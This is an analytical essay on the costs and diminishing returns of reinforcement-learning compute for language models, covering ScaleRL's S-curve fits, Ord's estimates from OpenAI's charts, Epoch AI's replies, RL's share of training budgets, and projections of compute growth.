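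Patel disputes Sutton's claim that starting from human data leads to a dead end. AlphaGo began with human games, AlphaZero learned Go from scratch, and both became superhuman, though AlphaZero was better. Patel therefore thinks a language model could be a good starting point for a system that learns from experience. Sutton replies that researchers could always have combined human knowledge with a scalable method, but in practice they got locked into the human knowledge. AlphaGo seems to be a counterexample, since it started from human games and still beat the best players.

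The bitter lesson is less helpful for choosing between two general methods, one wasteful and one efficient. It is also hardly an argument against research, since somebody had to invent self-play and the neural networks that won in computer vision. A data-efficient method would fit the lesson if its advantage lasted as compute grew, but not if it relied on hand-written assumptions about human learning that a larger training run could have discovered anyway.

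### Rare skills, private facts and new models

The amortisation argument only works when $n$ is large, and for many skills it never will be. ICLR Blogposts points out that language has a Zipfian distribution, in which a few patterns are very common and a huge number are rare. Training covers the common patterns almost automatically, but developers can't easily tell which of the rare ones they have missed.

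Suppose, again only as an illustration, that demand for skills is similar. The most common skill has 10 billion uses, the second half as many, the third a third as many, and so on through a million skills. At the earlier prices, only the top eight reach the 1.25 billion uses needed to break even, and they account for about 19% of all use. With the thousandfold better learner, the top 8,000 break even, which account for about 66%. Real skills overlap, and most should cost far less than $1 billion to train, so the true gap could be much smaller. But nearly all the extra coverage comes from skills the wasteful method could not profitably teach.

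How much this matters depends on the job. Patel notes that some jobs, such as travel agent, were predictable enough to automate long before modern AI. But he thinks software engineers face problems every day that are far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

Facts that exist only inside one organisation are harder still to train into a model. A new employee has to learn how the company's systems fit together, whom to ask for help and what usually goes wrong. Few people will ever need this information, and the laboratory doesn't have it when it trains the model. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* observes that successful products that keep learning after release have learned the same task from all their users. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, uses over 400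 million requests a day to learn which suggestions they accept. No single company could provide that much practice at its own procedures.

Zvi is more hopeful about specialised training. Companies already invest heavily in employees who may not be profitable for years. A company willing to spend as much on a model could train it for one narrow role and instruct it to pass anything unusual to a supervisor. He thinks few companies do this because models improve so quickly that the investment would soon be out of date. If progress slowed, more would find it worthwhile.

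A laboratory also has to pay for RL more than once, because each new base model has to go through it again. If the skill's 10 billion uses are spread over five generations of models, and each generation costs $1 billion to train, training costs 50 cents a use rather than 10. The skill is still profitable, but it now needs 6.25 billion uses to break even.

A laboratory wouldn't have to pay the full price for each new model. It can reuse its environments, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that laboratories also use successful rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Those examples could give the next model a head start. Some of the work still goes out of date. An accounting model needs new practice when the tax rules change, even if the base model stays the same.

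### Can long contexts fill the gap?

In-context learning could deal with all three problems. It needs neither a training run nor thousands of customers, and a company that keeps its notes as text can reuse them with the next model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes doing this with long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation, but the training loop it suggests is an untested sketch.

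Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much context a job would take. A person who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks in words for six hours, at 125 words a minute, processes roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. Recording a computer screen takes far more tokens. At two images a second and 250 tokens per image, a context of one million tokens holds only about half an hour of work, and one of 10 billion holds about eight months.

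Epoch AI found that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a one-million-token context would reach 35 million in little more than a year. But models don't always use a long context well. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, some models went off course and lost large sums well before their context was full. Long contexts can also be too expensive to offer, which is why Google DeepMind decided not to release a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

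Patel's main objection is also about cost. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Patel puts the size at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. Dividing the size of the model's parameters by its 15 trillion training tokens gives only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. Every organisation would need its own store, and at 320 kilobytes per token, Epoch AI's 35 million tokens would fill about 11 terabytes, some 80 times the size of the model.

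In-context learning makes $C$ in the break-even formula very small but increases $c$. This is worthwhile for a rare, valuable task but not for a common, low-value one. The trade may improve, since memory prices can fall and developers have several ways to shrink the cache. Patel acknowledges those methods and doubts that architecture is the real obstacle.

Patel also thinks storing everything is the wrong kind of learning. People forget most of what happens at work and keep a few useful lessons, and he cites people with near-perfect recall who struggle with abstractions. This is only an analogy, and a model might manage well with a complete record. He has more relevant evidence from Amodei, who told him that models can get worse at long contexts if developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills practised on short tasks may not extend to months of work, though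 he admits he may be reading too much into it.

An alternative is for the model to keep short notes, but Patel and Zvi disagree about how well this works. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He also complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undoes a hard-won optimisation after summarising a session, because the summary leaves out the reason for it. Zvi suggests putting the reason in a code comment, where the model will see it. That should work for facts someone can write down, but it is less clear that notes can convey judgement or a feel for what a particular client will accept.

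Notes and caches also keep each lesson in the deployment where the model learned it. If a thousand companies use the same model, it may have to learn the same thing a thousand times, unless the developer can move what it learned into the shared parameters. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* suggests that ways to do this may be closer than most people assume. The difficulty Patel raises is that ordinary training needs many examples of each lesson, and a single company may provide only one.

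## Do the returns to more reinforcement learning diminish?

The argument for scaling depends on the return on each extra dollar a laboratory spends on RL, which Sutskever suspects is falling. But "diminishing returns" can mean at least three things for a language model, and they call for different responses.

### What a flattening curve can mean

The mildest form of diminishing returns is log-linear growth, in which the score rises by the same number of points each time the laboratory multiplies its RL compute by ten. A laboratory that raises its RL spending from $1 million to $10 million, then $100 million, then $1 billion pays an extra $9 million, $90 million and $900 million for three equal gains. Charts of RL usually space tenfold increases in compute equally along the horizontal axis, so log-linear growth appears as a straight line and looks like steady progress despite the rising cost.

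A ceiling on the score is worse for the laboratory. Each tenfold increase in training then raises the score less than the one before, because the score is nearing a level that more training of the same kind will never exceed. Cheaper chips wouldn't help much, and the laboratory would have to change the training itself.

The curve may also flatten because the test has become too easy. A model that scores 97% can gain only three more points, even if its ability is growing as fast as ever. A harder test can reveal this, because the model's score on it will still be rising.

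Equal gains in test scores can also differ greatly in value. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model can't recover from a mistake, and its chance of success is the same at every step. Raising that chance from 50% to 59% increases the completion rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, while the same nine-point gain from 90% to 99% increases it from 35% to 90%. A laboratory may therefore reasonably spend a lot on gains that look small on a chart.

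### The ScaleRL experiments

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large, systematic study of these curves. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip, here Nvidia's GB200).

Most of their runs trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, usually in batches of 48 with 16 attempts at each problem. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each of those 16 times every 100 steps. Its score was the share of correct attempts.

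The researchers who developed ScaleRL, a reinforcement learning recipe, first tested each design choice in a fairly short run of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into the recipe, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see which mattered. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours.

To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

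$R(C)$ is the score after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

To see how it behaves, take a model that starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 1$. At compute 1, the fraction is 0.4 / 2, so the score is 0.40. At compute 10 it is 0.4 / 1.1, which gives 0.56, and at compute 100 it is 0.4 / 1.01, which gives 0.60. The last column of the table shows what someone would predict by drawing a straight line through the scores at 0.1, 1 and 10:

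| Compute | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.204 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.032 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.164 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.164 | 0.564 |
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.032 | 0.727 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.004 | 0.891 |

The two tenfold increases in the middle produce the same gain. A developer with only those three measurements would see perfect log-linear growth and no sign that the next tenfold increase would add only a fifth as much. So a straight line on a chart isn't evidence against a ceiling, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

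The exponent $B$ matters a great deal for cost. Rearranging the formula puts the gain already made over the gain still to come:

$$\frac{R - R_0}{A - R} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

Going from a tenth of the possible gain to nine-tenths raises the left side from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This takes 81 times as much compute if $B = 1$, but only 9 times as much if $B = 2$, which is about what Khatri and colleagues measured for ScaleRL.

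### How well did early training predict the rest?

For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half and used it to predict the second. The scores stayed close to the prediction, and the fitted ceiling was 0.645. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with Llama-4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and correctly predicted the scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

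The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, which here would be $R = A - D/C^B$, with $D$ a constant. Fitted to the same first half of the long run, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out some of the earliest measurements lowered that to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 with or without them. The two formulas are almost identical when compute is far above $C_{\text{mid}}$, so they differ mainly when a developer has only early data, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

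Repeating the same run three times changed the fitted ceiling by at most 0.015 in either direction, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. That is very consistent for RL, but the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score climbs quickly. They are also restricted to ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so they would produce one in that range whether or not a ceiling existed. The evidence for the ceiling is therefore the successful prediction, which covered a doubling of compute for the smaller model and slightly less than a tripling for Scout.

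A score of 0.645 still left room for improvement on the test, since more than a third of attempts were failing. Scout, the larger model, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute.

But the model may have been running out of new practice problems, because more compute in this study meant repeating the same ones. At 48 problems per step, the long run's 7,400 steps would cover the training set about seven times, and the larger batches used in that run would make it more. Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data, so it doesn't predict what would happen if a laboratory bought new problems along with the extra compute, as the large laboratories try to do.

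### Different recipes, different ceilings

Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, and the clearest case was a change in numerical precision. The software that generates the rollouts and the software that updates the model round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Anyone who had measured only the first version would have mistaken the effect of rounding for a limit of RL.

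Changing the update formula also helped. Two newer formulas had much higher ceilings than the one in *DAPO*, at least when this was the only change. Training on larger batches helped too, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, though both took longer to show a benefit.

A test with little compute can therefore favor a recipe that does worse at larger scale. In the earlier example, a second recipe with a ceiling of 0.7 and $C_{\text{mid}} = 3$ would score 0.33 at compute 1, against 0.40 for the first. The two would draw level at compute 7, and at 100 the second would lead by 0.69 to 0.60. Khatri and colleagues saw such crossings when they varied batch size and rollout length, and they connect them to Sutton's bitter lesson. They recommend using early training to estimate each recipe's ceiling and steepness, instead of picking the recipe that is ahead at that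 point.

The best settings can also change as compute grows. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studied RL in general rather than language models, found that the optimal model size, batch size and learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) follow power laws in compute. If language models behave similarly, a laboratory that keeps its small-scale settings for a large run will get less from the compute than it could.

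When Khatri and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from the ScaleRL recipe, most versions had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even going back to the *DAPO* update barely changed the ceiling, although it lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. At the lower value, going from a tenth of the gain to nine-tenths requires multiplying compute by about 12 instead of 9. It seems that a bad recipe can lower the ceiling, but once several ingredients are right, fixing one more mostly saves compute.

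The study also shows that scaling involves research. Runs other than the longest one used at least three-quarters of the 400,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory that put all of its compute into the baseline recipe would have done badly, because that recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

### Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts

The largest laboratories train at a far greater scale than this but rarely publish their curves, so Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* relies on the few charts that OpenAI had released.

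The o1 announcement included two charts of AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against the compute the model used to answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could see that both were logarithmic and covered almost exactly a factor of 100. Over that range, increasing the compute used to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

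So a tenfold increase was worth 30 points for inference and 16.5 for RL, which Ord treats as a ratio of two to one. To gain 60 points, RL would need twice as many tenfold increases as inference, or four instead of two. That is how he gets 10,000 times more RL compute for the same improvement as 100 times more inference. (Without the rounding, 60 / 16.5 is about 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of 4,300.)

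He took a second measurement from a chart released at the launch of o3, which shows o1's and o3's training on one line. Over four tenfold increases in RL compute, the score on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of 60 points would take about 7,400 times as much RL compute. This agrees well with the first measurement, though both charts are from one company and concern one kind of mathematics test.

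Ord also checked the ratio indirectly. If he is right, ten times as much RL should improve performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens (the square root of ten is 3.2). o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. On a programming test and a science test, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, though he noted that the result would fit if it was ten times o3's.

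Ord calculates that a gain as large as the step from one GPT model to the next would take a million times more RL compute. Each such step took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites two estimates, by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI, that a developer would need about 1,000 times more inference, or three tenfold increases, to match 100 times more training. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would need six.

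He presents this as an educated guess. The slopes determine how many tenfold increases RL needs, so a small error in them changes the result a lot. With the unrounded ratio of 1.8 instead of 2, the millionfold increase becomes about 285,000. With a ratio of 1.5 it would be about 32,000, and if RL were as effective as inference it would be 1,000. The calculation also assumes that an exchange rate measured on school mathematics holds for everything else that improved from one GPT model to the next.

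Ord bases his argument on the slope of the straight lines, not on a claim that RL has hit a ceiling, though he thinks the lines are probably the middle of an S-curve. RL looked like good value while laboratories spent so little on it, and he expected this to end once they spent as much on RL as on pretraining.

### Would a better recipe change the slope?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord and accepts much of his argument, including that for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra inference often seems a better use of compute than extra RL. The advantage may be greater than he thought, since his estimate mostly leaves out other ways to use inference, such as making many attempts and keeping the best. But the paper objects that the axes on the charts he used have no numbers, that he estimated the slopes from very few points, and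 that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. It advises treating the factor of 10,000 with caution.

Epoch AI also expects the slope to have improved. In the ScaleRL experiments, the new recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the training cost. Since then, developers have probably found better algorithms and built better and more varied tasks.

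If RL's slope doubled, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and his millionfold increase to a thousandfold one. But the ScaleRL comparison can't establish that the slope has doubled. It used much less compute than o1 or o3, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the slower recipe was a version of GRPO. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's recipe was that slow.

If the o3 chart's 26% and 88% lie on a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 100%, the exponent $B$ in the S-curve formula is only about 0.33, while ScaleRL's was about 2. This rough comparison could mean that OpenAI had a lot of room to improve, or that RL becomes much less efficient at the scale of the largest laboratories. We can't tell which, because the tests, models and tasks were all different.

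Inference also cannot always substitute for RL. Ord himself observes that RL enabled models to use longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. And Epoch AI points out that after more RL, models can do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. A laboratory that wants models to do those tasks has to pay for the training or find another way to teach them.

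### The curves that Microsoft and Meta published

Two more large companies have since published RL curves. Microsoft AI gives the more detailed account in *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters that uses 35 billion of them for each token. The model had not been trained on examples of reasoning before RL began, and the company reports log-linear improvement over "many thousands of steps".

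Those steps were large, with 128 attempts at each problem, compared with R1-Zero's 16, and up to 12,000 rollouts in a batch. About 440 full batches would contain as many rollouts as R1-Zero's entire run. Microsoft AI first made 16 attempts at a problem and dropped it if fewer than 5% or more than 80% succeeded, which avoids much of the waste described earlier. The biggest RL job ran on 4,864 chips, 4,096 of which only generated rollouts.

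Microsoft AI trained separate specialists for science and mathematics, for programming and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them into one model and trained that model with a little more RL. The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, 87.7% on a set of competitive programming problems, and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version.

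AIME has 30 problems a year, so at 97% the model misses fewer than one on average and has almost no room left to improve. Any flattening at that point is hard to interpret, whereas SWE-Bench Pro still leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

The straight lines are harder to interpret because they don't come from one uninterrupted run. Training sometimes collapsed, especially early in the project. Microsoft AI then collected about a million successful rollouts, trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. It used the same method to carry its progress to newer base models. It also raised the maximum rollout length in stages, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

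Khatri and colleagues' experiments suggest that longer rollouts raise the performance ceiling, and a better base model may do so too. An apparent log-linear climb may therefore be several S-curves in a row, with each change to the setup made before the previous curve flattened. This would be encouraging for laboratories, because they could keep making gains as long as they kept finding better recipes, even if each recipe eventually levelled off. But some of the gain would then come from the new base models, and crediting all of it to RL would overstate the returns to RL.

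Microsoft AI also doesn't give the total compute for its RL, so nobody can compare the slope with the one Ord found for OpenAI. The number of steps is a poor substitute, because a step with rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens can use much more compute than one with a limit of 8,000. The gain per tenfold increase in compute was therefore probably smaller than the gain per tenfold increase in steps.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) has the same limitation. Its charts show that the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt and the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts both grow log-linearly with the number of RL steps. But these tasks come from the training data, so the model could improve partly by remembering them. For new tasks, Meta says only that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably, and the text gives neither scores nor compute.

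RL can reduce the inference a task needs as well as increase it, which complicates Ord's view that RL's main achievement may be to let models think for longer. When Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty for long reasoning, the model first improved on tests such as the AIME by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. We don't know how much the inference needed changed in this case.

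### A straight line or an S-curve?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes more directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350 to see which predicted the later results better.

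Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better, while the straight line overestimated it by a growing amount. The runs therefore had different shapes despite sharing a base model and algorithm, and the only deliberate change was to about a tenth of the training problems.

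The predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, up to about twice the compute used for the fit. They were much less reliable for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also point out that Khatri's team had tested its predictions only on questions from the same source as the training problems, which is easier than predicting performance in a new area. A later section discusses how far skills carry over to untrained tasks.

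These results show again why steps are a poor measure of compute. Training ran for 1.75 times as many steps but used nearly twice the GPU-hours, so the later steps must have used up to a third more GPU time, on average, than the earlier ones.

Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model to explain the S-curve, in which RL mostly changes how often a language model chooses each of the strategies it already has. Progress is slow at first because the language model rarely chooses a strategy that works, so there are few successes to reinforce. It is fastest when successes and failures are both common, and slows when few failures are left to correct. They prove that a straight line and an S-curve both closely approximate a limited stretch of this process, although the proof simplifies training to a single problem. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) also derives the levelling-off from a simplified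 model of training.

If this explanation is right, the ceiling depends heavily on what the base model could already do. Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for this. RL usually raised the share of problems that the model solved on one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. There were exceptions, mostly where the base model had rarely succeeded. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. Meta's check might have missed a similar loss because it allowed only 16 attempts, too few to find many of the solutions that a model reaches only once in several hundred tries.

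Often, researchers can't measure the ceiling at all. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, wanted to relate pretraining to the returns from RL, but their runs were too short to pin down where the curves would end. They measured the slope in the middle instead. They warn that slopes measured very early in training or close to the ceiling tend to be smaller and less predictable. The S-curve formula gives the reason, since the gain from a small percentage increase in compute is proportional to

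$$\frac{(R - R_0)(A - R)}{A - R_0}$$

which is close to zero at both ends and largest halfway up. Two laboratories with equally good recipes could report very different returns just because they measured at different points.

Doubling compute is also a weak test of which shape is right. In the earlier example, suppose a developer who has trained up to compute 1 draws a straight line through the scores at 0.1 and 1. At compute 2, the line predicts 0.449 and the true score is 0.467, a difference small enough to pass for noise. At compute 10, the line and the curve agree exactly. The line overshoots only beyond that point, and at compute 100 it is too high by 0.13. The published checks cover a doubling or tripling of compute, but a laboratory deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on RL may need a forecast for ten times the compute or more.

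## When does adding reinforcement learning compute become expensive?

Increasing RL compute tenfold adds nine times the original cost. This was a small sum for the first reasoning models. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on RL for R1, at a time when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Ten times as much RL would have cost DeepSeek another $9 million.

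### From 1.01 to 11

Ord expresses the cost of RL as a share of the whole training bill. Suppose pretraining costs 1 and RL adds 1%, for a total of 1.01. Ten times more RL raises the total to 1.10, so the laboratory pays 9% more. Once RL costs as much as pretraining (parity), ten times more RL raises the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. If RL costs a fraction $r$ of pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by

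$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.01 times |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million, or by 500,000 if RL had only just matched pre-training. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips at its Colossus data centre. By Ord's calculation, xAI would have to replace each of those chips with five data centres the size of Colossus, and the run would use five years of the world's electricity.

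When a laboratory spends as much on RL as on pretraining, it can no longer treat RL as a negligible cost, although RL hasn't become less efficient. The ratio of RL to pretraining spending can also fall without rollouts becoming cheaper. If a laboratory spends ten times more on its next base model, the same amount of RL drops from 100% of pretraining spending to 10%. A company that builds on somebody else's free base model has no pretraining bill, so ten times more RL raises its total cost nearly tenfold from the start.

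### What share does RL take?

The closed laboratories do not publish how much of their training compute goes to RL. xAI came closest, with a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that, as Ord describes it, suggested the model used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The other figures come from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), which is about a programming model, and from outside estimates. Epoch AI gathered some of these estimates in May 2025, and Kourabi and Patel made others in January 2026.

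| Model | Released or estimated | Compute relative to pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 20% (probably too high) | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | under 1% | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | under 0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | Ord, from xAI's chart |
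| Alibaba's Qwen | January 2026 | about 5% | Kourabi and Patel |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100% | Cursor |

The figures for Gemini, Qwen and Composer are for all post-training, which can include supervised fine-tuning, so RL's own share may be lower.

The estimate for R1 assumes that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens, but the run DeepSeek described was much smaller. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts. At 12,000 tokens each (about what the first version of R1 used on an AIME problem), they would total 64 billion tokens, a thirtieth as many, and RL would have taken about 0.6% as much compute as pretraining. RL's actual cost relative to pretraining was higher, because R1 went through some further RL and generating tokens uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, but it still seems unlikely to have been anywhere near 20%.

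The two lowest figures are a poor guide to the cost of building a model better than any that exists. Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models on reasoning written by R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, so they benefited from RL that other companies had paid for.

Cursor reports that it scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model. If nearly all its post-training compute went to RL, and that compute only just exceeded what was used for pretraining, then total compute rose from about 1.05 to 2 times the pretraining amount, which is slightly less than double. Another twentyfold increase in RL would raise the total from 2 to 21 times the pretraining amount.

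A later model, Composer 2.5 (May 2026), may have gone well past parity. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, says that Cursor's launch graphic attributes about 85% of the model's compute to Cursor's additional training and RL, which would be 5.7 times the compute behind the base model. Digital Applied (2026) credits the same figure to an outside analysis by DataCamp, so it may be an estimate. Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it didn't have to pay for pretraining the base model.

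There is less evidence about the largest laboratories. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL but working quickly to raise this to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from parity. But three months later, Kourabi and Patel believed that Google's spending on post-training was still small relative to other laboratories', even after an increase for Gemini 3.

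### How the 2025 forecasts fared

OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1, with ten times as much RL compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that if laboratories kept up that pace, RL would reach the limit of total training compute within about a year. RL compute could then grow only about as fast as the total, or fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow. Epoch AI added that a shortage of suitable problems could stop RL scaling sooner, and that better data and algorithms could keep models improving quickly even after compute growth slowed.

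Ord expected that another tenfold increase might give laboratories one more jump beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quoted Epoch AI's researchers as saying that post-training probably couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year.

If laboratories had slowed down like this and nothing else had changed, RL should have added a fifth as many points per year as before, assuming log-linear returns. Growing compute tenfold every four months gives three tenfold increases a year, while growing it fourfold a year gives only 0.6 of one on a log scale.

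The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no such drop through September 2026. Epoch AI scored GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. The best models therefore improved by about 16 points a year over that period, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index doesn't show how much of the rise came from RL, and some of it may have come from pretraining. Transformer wrote that pretraining growth had paused because laboratories were short of chips, OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 had disappointed, and RL offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. It expected larger pretraining runs to become attractive again once RL was no longer cheap. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI had built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and had fixed its pretraining problems by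 January 2026.

Each tenfold increase in RL compute may also have produced larger gains, as developers found better recipes and spent more on environments. Some laboratories may still have been able to increase RL compute cheaply. If Google really was at 5%, it could have multiplied its RL compute by ten and raised its training bill by only 43%.

So the forecasts may well have been right about cost, but they were wrong if read as predicting that AI progress would slow visibly by late 2026, at least on this index. A rise on the index does not show that models have become useful at work, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, including the two that topped the index.

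### The limit after parity

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can still grow faster than total training compute, but only for a short time. Suppose RL and pretraining each use one unit of compute, the laboratory's training compute grows fourfold a year, and all the growth goes to RL. In the first year, the total rises from 2 units to 8 and RL grows sevenfold, from 1 to 7. In the second year, the total rises to 32 and RL grows only 4.4-fold, to 31. After that, RL grows at almost the same rate as the total. If the laboratory also expands pretraining, RL growth has to slow sooner.

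Fourfold growth may not last either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the world because together they used only 15 to 20% of that stock. If their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's stock, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds data centres. To sustain fourfold growth, the world's spending on AI infrastructure would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

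More recent figures are mixed. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A month later it put the annual growth in spending on compute at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The table shows how long RL would take to grow at each of these rates:

| Growth in compute per year | Ten times more RL | 1,000 times more | 1,000,000 times more |
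|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 25 months | 6 years | 13 years |
| 2.5 times | 30 months | 7.5 years | 15 years |

Ord thinks RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce a gain the size of a new GPT generation, or a thousandfold if better training recipes had doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Even on the thousandfold estimate, a laboratory that relied on RL compute alone would wait at least five years for such a gain.

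Training runs can't keep getting longer to make up the difference. Epoch AI found that their length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because longer ones make little economic sense. Laboratories also need compute for experiments. At the three companies Epoch AI could examine, experiments and other research work used more compute than the final training runs.

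Laboratories may be able to expand RL faster than raw computing power grows, because most of the chips in a large RL job, like Microsoft AI's, only generate rollouts. Generating rollouts on long tasks is much like running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power, because newer systems also improved in memory and in communication between chips. If laboratories could expand RL 4.6-fold each year, a tenfold increase would take about 18 months.

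### The running cost of longer reasoning

Ord is at least as concerned about the cost of running models after training. When RL leads a model to reason 30 times longer, each answer costs about 30 times more to produce. Unlike the cost of training, this cost grows with every new user. Ord points out that the leading companies already spent more on running their models than on training them.

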